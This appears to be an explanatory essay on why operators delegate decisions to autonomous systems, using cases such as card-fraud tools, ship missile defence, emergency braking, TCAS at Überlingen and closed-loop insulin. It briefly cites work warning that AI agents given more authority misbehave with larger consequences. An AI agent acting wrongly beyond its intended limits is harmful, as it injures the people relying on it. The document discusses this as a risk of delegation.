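# Why operators delegate to autonomous systems: speed, precision, endurance and removing people from danger

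## What it means to hand an operation over to a machine

Delegation to an autonomous system means giving a machine authority to decide and act within set limits, without asking a person about each action. Armed forces, airlines, mining companies, hospitals, banks and network defenders all delegate in this way, as do people who use AI agents, which are AI models with tools for acting, such as running code or sending messages. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the system to work and is responsible for its use. Operators usually justify delegation by saying that the machine reacts faster, works more precisely, keeps going when people tire, or goes where people would get hurt. Whether such a reason holds depends on exactly what the operator has handed over, and people use the same few terms for quite different arrangements.

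Card payments are a familiar example. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), a report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense, reports that the American card industry's tools monitor more than 1,200 transactions a second across more than 1.3 billion cards and identify a fraudulent transaction within 10 milliseconds. If a bank lets such a tool decline the payments it flags, the bank, as operator, has delegated the decision to refuse a customer's payment. The software may only approve or decline payments on the bank's own cards, and nobody at the bank sees a payment before the shop's terminal shows the answer. Fraud staff may ring the cardholder later and correct a mistake, but they did not make the original decision, for which the bank is still responsible.

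### Delegation, automation and autonomy

The Defense Science Board defines autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. The operator grants this authority. The boundaries are the system's operating limits, which set the place, time, target, kind of action or amount within which it may act alone. For example, a bank sets an operating limit when it lets its tool decline payments up to 2,000 dollars and sends larger ones to a member of staff.

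The Board distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by their abilities. A system is automated rather than autonomous if it follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to compose different courses of action and select among them to reach a goal, based on information about the world, itself and the situation. For example, a rule that declines every foreign payment above a fixed sum is automation. A tool that checks the purchase against the cardholder's history, and then chooses between approving it, declining it and asking for further proof of identity, comes closer to autonomy. The Board does not apply this distinction strictly, since it describes the card industry's tools as "automated" in a list of examples of autonomous techniques.

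An operator can delegate to a simple system or a sophisticated one, and a system's sophistication gives little indication of how much the operator has delegated to it. A circuit breaker follows one fixed rule, yet it cuts the power without anyone's approval. Route-planning software may compose and compare many plans but have authority only to suggest one.

Some people use the words more loosely. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, discusses a definition covering any device that performs all or part of a function a person did or could do. Under that definition, an autonomous system is just a highly automated one. Ito says such systems are not new, citing an Austrian attack on Venice in 1849. The Board's definition would exclude the weapons used there, because no weapon of 1849 could choose among courses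 of action. This narrower definition is more useful for judging the reasons for delegating, because delegating means giving up that choice.

The person who delegates keeps some control. The Board grants that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, and it expects military systems to act under policy and a commander's direction. In its scheme, a machine may continue learning during a mission, but only people may change the mission's parameters or the rules of engagement.

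### Four functions, and where the person stands

Operators often hand over part of a task and keep the rest. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

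IBM's Watson for Oncology is an example of a partial handover. According to the Defense Science Board, the system had taken in more than 12 million pages of medical content and could recommend treatments to oncologists within 30 seconds. It did the reading and analysis, and partly performed the third function by proposing a treatment. Doctors still chose the treatment, and clinical staff carried it out. The bank's card tool performs all four functions if it is allowed to decline payments.

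The framework has limits. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) argues that taxonomies of automation levels are largely descriptive and do not tell a designer how or why to assign a particular task to a person or a machine. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, add that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so their predictions do not match what is observed. The four functions are still useful for describing what an operator handed over, but they do not explain why the operator did so.

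Another set of terms describes the person's position while the system acts. A person *in* the loop must approve each action. A person *on* the loop can watch the system and stop it. A person *out of* the loop cannot approve or stop an action in time. These positions depend on the decision window, the time between when a threat or need becomes detectable and the last moment at which acting still helps. A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop if the machine announces its action a minute ahead, but out of the loop if it acts within 10 milliseconds.

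The Defense Science Board defines the middle position differently. Its overseer in the loop confirms ordinary actions and denies those outside the system's design constraints or operational context. Its overseer on the loop steps in as needed to allow such actions, so that the machine can use an opportunity its designers did not foresee. This is a different job from stopping a machine that is about to do harm, and an author may mean either one by "on the loop".

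A person can also be in the loop for some functions and out of it for others. The oncologist is out of the loop while the software reads its 12 million pages, but in the loop for the treatment.

### Remote operation

In remote operation, a person controls the machine from somewhere else and still makes the decisions. In naval mine clearance, as the Defense Science Board described it in 2016, an autonomous underwater vehicle searched for and detected mines. People on a crewed ship in the minefield then disposed of them using a second vehicle, which they operated by remote control. The Navy had delegated only the search, and its sailors were farther from each mine but still in the minefield.

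An unmanned vehicle is therefore not necessarily autonomous. By the time of the Board's study, the US military had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, 40 percent of all its aircraft, but the Board found that people remotely operated the vast majority of the department's robots and unmanned vehicles.

The distinction between remote control and autonomy matters especially for the argument from danger. A pilot who flies an aircraft from a cabin on another continent can't be shot down, yet still makes every decision. The case for autonomy therefore needs a further reason, such as the risk that the radio link will fail, or the operator's wish to have more aircraft in the air than its pilots can fly one at a time. The number of machines one person can run at once is called the fan-out.

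### The reasons operators give

The Defense Science Board names six operational challenges that autonomy can ease: rapid decision-making, a high volume or variety of data, intermittent communications, complex coordinated action, danger, and the need for persistence and endurance. In its *Strategic Roadmap for Unmanned Systems*, completed in 2018, the Department of the Navy expects unmanned and autonomous systems to reduce personnel, risk to personnel and operating costs, to stay out longer and reach further, to process data faster and more accurately, and to support a faster decision cycle.

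The Board describes kinds of mission, while the Navy describes benefits to the owner. The Navy also treats unmanned and autonomous systems together, so its list doesn't separate the benefits of removing the crew from those of delegating decisions. The last column below sorts the benefits by how far remote operation would already provide each one.

| Challenge on the Defense Science Board's list | Nearest item on the Department of the Navy's list | Is remote operation enough? |
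| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid decision-making | Faster decision cycle | No. A person still decides, and the link adds delay |
| Volume and variety of data | Faster, more accurate data processing | No. The distant person faces the same data |
| Intermittent communications | None | No. It depends on the link |
| Complex coordinated action | None | Partly. The controllers have to keep in step with one another |
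| Danger | Less risk to personnel | Yes, if the link holds and the controller is out of range |
| Persistence and endurance | Greater persistence and range | Partly. Crews can work in shifts, but someone has to watch throughout |
| None | Fewer personnel, lower operating costs | Not by itself. Each machine still needs a controller |

The Board does not list precision separately among its six entries, although elsewhere it credits unmanned vehicles with better accuracy. It treats cost as a real but secondary benefit that is hard to quantify for the military.

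The Board concluded that the department must adopt autonomy faster, and the Navy wants unmanned systems in every aspect of naval operations. Because both documents argue for more autonomy, their lists are good evidence of what operators hope to gain but weaker evidence of what they have gained. The Board partly concedes this when it writes that "perceived improvements in performance and cost" largely drove the growth in unmanned systems and that the actual advantages are "more complex".

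According to a common slogan, robots should do work that is "dull, dirty and dangerous". Dull work is long or repetitive, like watching an empty stretch of sea. Dirty work exposes people to filth or contamination, as in dismantling a nuclear plant, and dangerous work can injure or kill them. Some people add "distant". Remote operation keeps people away from the dirt and most of the danger, but it does little about the dullness, since somebody still has to watch the screen. The case for letting the machine itself decide is most direct when a person can't react fast enough or process all the data, or when the communications link fails, and the slogan covers none of these situations.

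### What a reason has to show

People who argue for delegating a task to a machine make at least one of three claims: a person cannot do the task, a person does it worse, or the downsides of having a person do it are too great. These claims are adapted from the psychologist Christopher Wickens's account of what automation is for, which De Winter and Dodou (2011) quote in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. In his account, automation performs functions that people cannot perform because of inherent limitations, performs functions that they perform poorly or only with a high workload, and assists them where they show limitations.

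Different reasons for delegating a task to a machine need different evidence. Showing that a person cannot do the task requires comparing a known human limit with what the task demands. Showing that a person does it worse requires measuring the person and the machine on the same cases. A claim about cost requires a price for each, and it can stop being true when prices change.

Operators tend to compare the machine with an unaided person and leave out Wickens's last purpose, assistance. A machine that wins that comparison may still do worse than a person using a good machine. The Department of the Navy maintains that people and unmanned systems together far exceed either alone, though it gives no figures.

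The bank's card tool judges a payment in 10 milliseconds, which no person can do, but a customer at a till can wait longer than that. The case for using the tool is therefore a very strong argument about cost, rather than about what people cannot do. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each payment, 1,200 payments a second would keep 36,000 reviewers busy at every moment. If the tool passed on only the most suspicious payment in every thousand, reviewers would receive 1.2 payments a second, and 36 of them could handle the work. (The 30 seconds and the one in a thousand are invented for illustration.) The case for letting the tool decline payments on its own then depends on whether customers will put up with a half-minute wait and whether reviewers judge the doubtful payments any better than the tool does.

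The Defense Science Board observes that a commercial firm can give the easy parts of a problem to a machine and leave the hard parts to people, but that in a contested environment it may be difficult or impossible to bring people in to make up for the machine's limitations.

### Fitts's list and the objection to it

The best-known general comparison of what people and machines each do better is in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a study of how to divide responsibility between them in American air traffic control. Fitts and colleagues judged that people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time, reasoning inductively, and exercising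 judgement. They judged machines better at five: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

Fitts and colleagues cite a 1947 experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a movement when they used the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. Fitts and colleagues remark that an automatic pilot would respond much more quickly. In humans' favor, they note that the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night.

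Fitts and colleagues held that money, training and the upkeep of skills also bear on the choice between person and machine, although their list, read literally, implies a simpler rule of giving each function to whichever does it better. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. The roles they considered for people ranged from none, under fully automatic control, to primary control with the help of good equipment for analysing and displaying data.

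Parts of the list are out of date. De Winter and Dodou pointed out in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers, and that computers surpassed people at chess and, under certain circumstances, at recognising faces. Any claim that people or machines are better at something therefore needs a date and a named machine. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a description of the main pattern in what designers choose to automate. Fitts himself was more critical, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

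The way a task is described also largely determines whether a person or a machine seems better suited to it. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the person becomes comparable to a machine. An autopilot does better than a pilot if the job is described as levelling the aircraft after a disturbance, but the comparison looks quite different if the job is to land safely after a failure that nobody planned for.

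In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) altogether reject allocating functions by comparing the strengths of people and machines. The first half of the title is the nickname for the list of those strengths, from "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The method assumes that a designer can give a person's function to a machine without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, in that it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would have designers ask how to make people and machines work well together instead of which should do what.

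The Defense Science Board recalls, for example, that many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s happened when the crew was trying to do one thing, such as stay on the glide slope during an approach, while the flight management computer was executing another, such as breaking off the landing and going around. Fitts's list doesn't include working out what the computer is doing, because that task didn't exist before the computer.

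Researchers agree on much of this. Parasuraman and colleagues also hold that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Fitts and colleagues themselves warned that people make poor monitors of machines, and that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. The dispute is over whether comparing people with machines is still worthwhile. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of human-machine partnership are hard to test and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) reports an intermediate position from a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who see allocation as exploring the trade-offs among several possible arrangements.

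The objection changes what counts as evidence for the three claims, though it does not refute them. A machine may beat a person at one function without improving the operation as a whole, because people must now watch the machine, maintain it and take over when it fails. A fair comparison is between the whole operation with the machine, including this added work, and the whole operation without it.

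A decision to delegate should also account for the machine's rare but large mistakes. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes systems that act correctly according to their model of the world when that model doesn't match the situation they are in. In *When AI agents misbehave*, Woods (2025) expects the same of AI agents as people delegate more authority to more capable software. He warns that the more capable the software is, the larger the consequences when it misbehaves. A fraud detection tool that mistakes a customer's holiday spending for theft might decline a restaurant payment. If the tool also has authority to close accounts, the same mistake could leave the customer abroad without money.

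## Speed: when there is less time to act than a person needs to decide

Operators who say they delegate for speed may mean that a decision has to be made faster than a person can make it. They may also mean that there are more decisions than their staff can handle, as with card payments. Some mean that a rival with faster machines would get ahead of them, which is a matter of competition rather than human limits. The Defense Science Board (2016) expects autonomy to improve both the quality and the speed of decisions when time is short.

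Too little time and too many decisions call for different remedies. An operator with too many decisions to make can hire more people, although this may be absurdly expensive, as it would be for the bank with its 36,000 reviewers. Hiring doesn't shorten reaction time, because ten people can't notice a threat and press a button faster than one, and they may be slower if they have to agree first.

### The argument from the decision window

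The argument from reaction time runs as follows.

1. The decision window is shorter than the time a competent person needs to notice the threat, understand it, choose a response and pass on the order.
2. Action after the window has closed is useless, or makes things much worse.
3. A machine can take the right action within the window.
4. A person must therefore decide in advance when the machine should act, and leave the action to the machine.

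When operators delegate for speed, a person still decides, but earlier and about a kind of case rather than a particular one. For example, a captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic has decided to shoot at anything that approaches in a certain way, without knowing what will approach.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, neither of which follows from the machine's speed. The operator must have no way to extend the time available to act, and the machine's mistaken actions must do less harm than its correct actions prevent.

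### A missile coming over the horizon

The standard military example is the defence of a warship against a sea-skimming missile. The missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is quite close, which limits the time to respond.

From a height *h*, a straight line of sight reaches the horizon at a distance of √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, the distance to the horizon is then about 4.12 × √*h*. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar can first detect the missile when the two horizons meet:

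distance ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the radar's line of sight is 18.4 km plus 9.2 km, or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second takes about 32 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, that the ship's interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second, and that it must hit the missile at least 2 km away so that the debris doesn't reach the ship. The interceptor needs 2 seconds to fly 2 km. That leaves the crew about 73 seconds to decide if the missile is the slower one and 18 if it is the faster one. If the captain wants the first interception at 8 km, to leave time for a second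 shot if the first misses, the time to decide drops to about 47 seconds for the slower missile and 5 seconds for the faster one.

An officer with 73 seconds can look at the track, check it against known flights and give an order, but one with 5 seconds can do little more than press a button that somebody has told them to press. Whether people are too slow to defend a ship therefore depends on the speed of the missile and on how many shots the captain wants to take.

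The need to act faster than a person can decide is much clearer with close-in weapons. The crew can set the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, to find, track and fire at incoming missiles without further orders. These guns are a last defence with a range of only a few kilometres, and the faster missile crosses the final 2 km in 2.4 seconds.

An officer who has time to decide about one missile can also run out of time when several arrive together. If four of the faster missiles arrive at once and the officer needs 10 seconds for each, the officer needs 40 seconds and has 18. More officers could divide the missiles, but they would need some of those 18 seconds to agree who takes which, unless they had settled it beforehand.

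### Automatic emergency braking

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If its driver takes a second and a half to react, roughly what the pilots in the 1947 experiment needed to begin a movement, the car goes 21 metres before the brakes come on. Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead with sensors and applies the brakes itself when a collision is imminent.

The largest body of evidence on whether this works comes from PARTS, a partnership between the American road safety regulator and carmakers. The non-profit company MITRE does its analysis. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states, which gave a sample of 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

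Equipped and unequipped cars may differ in how much and where people drive them, and the police reports don't record mileage. The analysts therefore compared how often each group of cars hit the vehicle in front, which the system should prevent, with how often other vehicles hit them from behind. Being hit from behind should depend on how much a car is on the road, not on whether it can brake itself. If unequipped cars hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and equipped cars do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49 percent. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

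On this measure, equipped cars had 49.1 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes (95 percent confidence interval 48.5 to 49.7). The reduction was 55.3 percent for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8 percent for those with a serious or fatal one. The overall reduction rose from 45.5 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023. F&I and Showroom reports that a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, based on police reports from 25 states, found 43 percent lower rear-end crash rates for pickup trucks with the system.

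An earlier PARTS study, reported by Autoblog (2022), allows a rough test of whether the machine has to act or a warning is enough. Cars that only warned the driver had 16 percent fewer rear-end crashes than cars with neither system, while cars that warned and also braked had 49 percent fewer. Drivers weren't randomly assigned to cars, so some of the gap may come from differences between the cars or their buyers. Still, the gap is large, and the decision-window argument predicts such a gap because a warning only helps if the driver reacts in time, while an automatic system can brake before the driver reacts.

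PARTS knew only whether the factory had fitted the system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash. Drivers who had switched it off would make the measured benefit too small. The measured benefit could also be too large if equipped cars sometimes brake for no reason and the vehicle behind hits them, because those crashes would add to the comparison group. CarExpert mentions reports of this "phantom" braking in some models but doesn't say how often it happens. PARTS defends its choice of comparison group by citing studies that checked it against miles driven.

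The results for pedestrians and cyclists are much weaker. Cars with a version of the system designed to detect them had 8.5 percent fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. The brakes are equally quick in both cases, so the difference is probably because a person stepping into the road is harder to recognise than the back of a car and often appears later. Fast brakes then help little, because the third premise, that the machine can take the right action in time, is often false.

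### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, busy with something else or unconscious. Tight turns can drain blood from a pilot's head, and a pilot who blacks out can't decide anything, however much time there is. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of deaths in the F-16 fighter.

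The laboratory's solution is software that predicts the aircraft's path and pulls it up if it is about to hit the ground. Fighter Sweep, a site written by pilots, recounts a case in which a student pilot lost control at 17,000 feet, about 15 seconds from the ground. The software began the recovery at 8,760 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 652 knots. At that speed, an aircraft pointing straight down would have had about 8 seconds left. Most such blackouts can last far longer than the whole fall. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a head-up display video of the software recovering an aircraft whose pilot was unconscious, reported as the fourth confirmed save.

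The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. That figure is an estimate, and the saves don't confirm it, because calculating a success rate also requires counting the crashes that happened anyway. The saves are still strong evidence that the system prevents crashes, because each aircraft was on course to hit the ground and it is hard to believe that many of the pilots would have recovered without help.

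Counts of saves also leave out nuisance activations, in which the software takes over from a pilot who is fully in control. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an early pull-up would spoil the manoeuvre and might expose the aircraft to an enemy's radar. The laboratory's testing, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This shows that the recovery works once it starts, but not how often needless recoveries would start in ordinary flying. Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. This is weak evidence that needless recoveries are rare, since pilots would probably have complained if the software kept taking over for no reason.

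The pilot can override the software, as Defence Blog notes, but doesn't have to do anything for it to act. This gives a conscious pilot who knows better the final say, while still allowing the software to rescue a pilot who is unconscious. If it needed approval first, it would fail in the cases where it is needed most.

### Why pilots obey the collision-avoidance system over the controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, which chooses the manoeuvre but leaves the pilot to fly it. It sends radio queries to other aircraft, normally within about 14 nautical miles, and uses their transponders' automatic replies to calculate the time until each one is closest. ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, gave the timing of its warnings in a 2002 letter to member states, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*. A traffic advisory, which only warns the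 crew, comes 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, and a resolution advisory, which instructs them to make a manoeuvre such as a climb or descent, comes 15 to 35 seconds before it. If both aircraft have the system, the two sets coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a working collision-avoidance system (TCAS). The controller in Zurich responsible for both aircraft noticed the conflict late. The timeline comes from the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

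| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb". The crew has just begun to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear | |
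| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no assigned duties on that flight pointed out the system's instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed at a safe distance if both crews had accurately followed their first resolution advisories.

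The decision time that mattered was that of both crews and the controller together. Thirty-six seconds is plenty of time for one pilot to move the controls, but it is short for two crews and a controller to find out what each of them is doing and agree on a plan. The controller didn't know about either resolution advisory, and the Tupolev's captain may not have known that TCAS would normally give the other aircraft the opposite instruction.

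The crews had seen each other's aircraft, but they couldn't rely on their eyes either. According to the BFU, people judge height and distance very badly at night and at high altitude. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, so neither crew could have recognised how near the other was until several seconds before impact. The controller's display refreshed every 12 seconds, during which the aircraft came 4.4 km closer. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. FlightGlobal reports advice to trust TCAS first because its data are faster and more accurate than the controller's.

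Even a pilot with good judgement has another reason to obey. ICAO warns that a crew that ignores a resolution advisory loses the protection of its own system and also restricts the choices open to the other aircraft's system. The other aircraft is then worse protected than if the first had carried no TCAS. Coordination works only if each side can count on the other, so crews have to decide before takeoff whether they will obey.

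The rules in force in 2002 didn't settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. International rules left pilots free to use their best judgement, and FlightGlobal maintains that both crews followed their own countries' standard procedures. The BFU found contradictory guidance in the Tupolev's operating manual, which prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction but also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. Contradictory instructions had already contributed to a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that injured people on board.

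ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) sets out the changes that followed the Japanese investigation. Under the amended wording, pilots must respond to a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO lets pilots disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and gives stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings precedence over TCAS.

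Before the accident, engineers had already developed a software change that was a possible alternative to relying on obedience alone. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the changed version would have reversed its first instruction when the Tupolev kept descending, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal. Designers can therefore allow for some cases in which one crew doesn't follow its instructions, although the other crew must still follow theirs.

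### Where the argument fails

Überlingen was also a case in which a person had enough time to act. Both aircraft were in radio contact with Zurich more than five minutes before they collided. The controller had until 103 seconds before the collision to tell the Tupolev to descend and keep the aircraft properly separated, but he gave the instruction a minute too late. He was working at two desks on two radio frequencies and trying to bring in a delayed Airbus. Technicians had disconnected his telephone lines, and their work had also disabled a visual alert that would have shown him the danger about two and a half minutes before the collision. A colleague was resting in the lounge, a practice that the BFU says management had tolerated for years.

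The controller had too much to attend to at once, and a second controller at the other desk would probably have relieved him of enough work to see the conflict in time. Hiring can solve this kind of speed problem, and it is a cheaper and earlier remedy than a faster machine. An operator who looked only at the last 36 seconds would miss it and conclude that aviation needed the machine. Airlines still need TCAS because controllers will sometimes fail, but having it doesn't justify leaving one person in charge of two desks.

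Operators can sometimes also lengthen the window. If the warship gets its radar picture from an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon formula gives a distance of about 235 km. If the radar can pick out a small missile against the sea at that distance, the faster missile needs more than four and a half minutes to arrive, and the slower one about 13. An aircraft on constant patrol is expensive and the enemy may shoot it down, but a navy that declines to pay for one has partly chosen the short window it cites as a reason to delegate.

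Other steps often take longer than the human decision. The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds after receiving the TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. A machine that flew the manoeuvre itself could have saved most of the two seconds and perhaps some of the 12, but a heavy aircraft always takes time to change course.

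The same check is also useful in longer operations. If a commander takes 2 minutes to approve an air strike and the aircraft takes 40 minutes to arrive, automating the approval would save less than 5 percent of the total time. The commander could save just as much by deciding while the aircraft is on its way.

A fast machine can also misidentify what it detects. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft that they had classified as threats. The risk of such errors should count more heavily against delegation when a mistaken action would do more harm, and ship defence differs sharply from the civilian systems in this respect.

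| System | What it may do | How it recognises the threat | Likely cost of a false action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brake | Sensors detect a vehicle or person ahead | A jolt, occasionally a crash from behind |
| Ground collision avoidance | Pull up | The ground stays where the map has it | A spoiled manoeuvre |
| TCAS | Tell the crew to climb or descend | The other aircraft reports its own altitude | A departure from the assigned height |
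| Close-in ship defence | Fire | The approaching object may hide or imitate something else | Possibly the deaths of everyone on a friendly or civilian aircraft |

TCAS has a particularly narrow task because its designers left out the cases in which it would be unreliable. According to ICAO, it gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet or against aircraft that don't report their altitude, and its advisories never include turns, because it can't measure direction accurately enough.

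A simple calculation shows why the last column matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *B* the harm that a correct action prevents, and *C* the harm that a false one causes. If there is no time for a person to check, acting is better than doing nothing when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless jolt, a car should brake whenever the chance of a crash is above about 1 percent. If shooting down an airliner is three times as bad as a missile striking the ship, the gun should fire only when the chance of a missile is above 75 percent. (The ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the second.)

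The probability that an alarm is right also depends on how common real threats are. A ship's system might recognise 99 of every 100 missiles and mistake one in every 1,000 harmless objects for a missile. In peacetime, perhaps one approaching object in 10,000 is a missile. For every 10,000 objects, the system would then flag about one missile and ten harmless objects, so an alarm would be right about 9 percent of the time. In a battle where one object in ten is a missile, an alarm would be right about 99 percent of the time. The system is equally fast and accurate in both situations, but the captain has good reason to let it fire on its own only in the second. Those who authorise automatic fire in advance must therefore specify when and where it is allowed, and somebody has to switch it off when the battle is over.

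## Precision: doing the task more exactly and more consistently

People use "precision" to mean accuracy (hitting the point aimed at), consistency (doing the task the same way every time) or identification (aiming at the right thing). A machine can be very good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a ship's gun that mistakes an airliner for a missile may still hit it squarely.

Precision is a reason to delegate only if the machine does better because it makes the decisions, rather than because it has sensors or guidance that a person could also use. For example, a gunner who switches to guided shells becomes more accurate without handing over any decision.

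### Hitting the point and choosing the point

Weapons engineers usually describe accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius around the aim point within which half the shots fall. Suppose that shots scatter equally in all directions, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along each axis. The chance that a shot lands farther away than *R* is then e^(−*R*²/2σ²). That chance must be one half when *R* equals the CEP, so the chance of landing within *R* is

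*P* = 1 − 2^(−(*R*/CEP)²)

A warhead might have to land within 10 metres of its target to destroy it. With a CEP of 50 metres, *R*/CEP is 0.2 and *P* is about 3 percent. With a CEP of 5 metres, *R*/CEP is 2 and *P* is about 94 percent. A commander would have to fire 100 shots with the less accurate weapon to get a 94 percent chance of at least one hit, and about 97 of them would miss.

The formula covers only scatter. If someone enters map coordinates that are 30 metres off, the weapon with the 5-metre CEP will land near the wrong spot every time and almost never hit. A weapon with a 30-metre CEP would hit about 4 percent of the time by luck. Consistency makes a constant error more harmful here, but also easier to notice and correct.

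Accurate aim is useful only if the target has been identified correctly. If errors of aim and identification are independent, the chance of hitting the right target is *P* multiplied by the chance of correct identification. Suppose identification is correct 60 percent of the time (a figure invented for illustration). The weapon with the 5-metre CEP then hits the right target in 56 percent of attacks. Halving the CEP again would raise that to only 60 percent, while improving identification to 90 percent would raise it to 84 percent. With identification at 60 percent, the accurate weapon also hits the wrong target in 38 percent of attacks, compared with about 1 percent for the inaccurate weapon, though the latter's many misses do damage elsewhere.

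The tenfold improvement in CEP doesn't require autonomy, because a guided bomb can steer itself to coordinates a person chose. An autonomous weapon takes over identifying the target, and better guidance doesn't affect how accurately it does that.

### Insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin lets their glucose rise, which damages the body over the years, and too much can make them lose consciousness. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. The patient doesn't approve each dose but, with most systems, still tells the pump about meals.

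Brown and colleagues published the best-known trial of such a system in 2019, with funding from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. They randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or older to either a closed-loop system called Control-IQ or a sensor and pump without it. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a 2021 review, the closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent over six months, a gain of nearly two and a half hours a day, while the other group's stayed at 59 percent. The closed-loop group also spent less time with low glucose than the other group, and nobody dropped out.

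The trial is good evidence for delegation because both groups had a sensor and a pump, and differed mainly in who or what adjusted the dose. A smaller trial, *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, supports the result. Its 36 adults used each arrangement for 12 days, in random order. With automatic dosing, they spent 69 percent of the time in range and 1.6 percent below it, compared with 61 percent and 3.5 percent without automatic dosing.

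The gain from automating an insulin pump probably comes from consistency, since software can revise the dose every few minutes and few patients would do that even if they had the time. Accuracy doesn't change, because the pump measures out a dose equally well whether a person or a program orders it. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of an open-source system, and its results fit this explanation. The users' time in the target glucose range rose from 66 to 76 percent at night, when most people are asleep, but only from 67 to 72 percent during the day. The study had no control group, so changes in the users' habits may explain some of the improvement.

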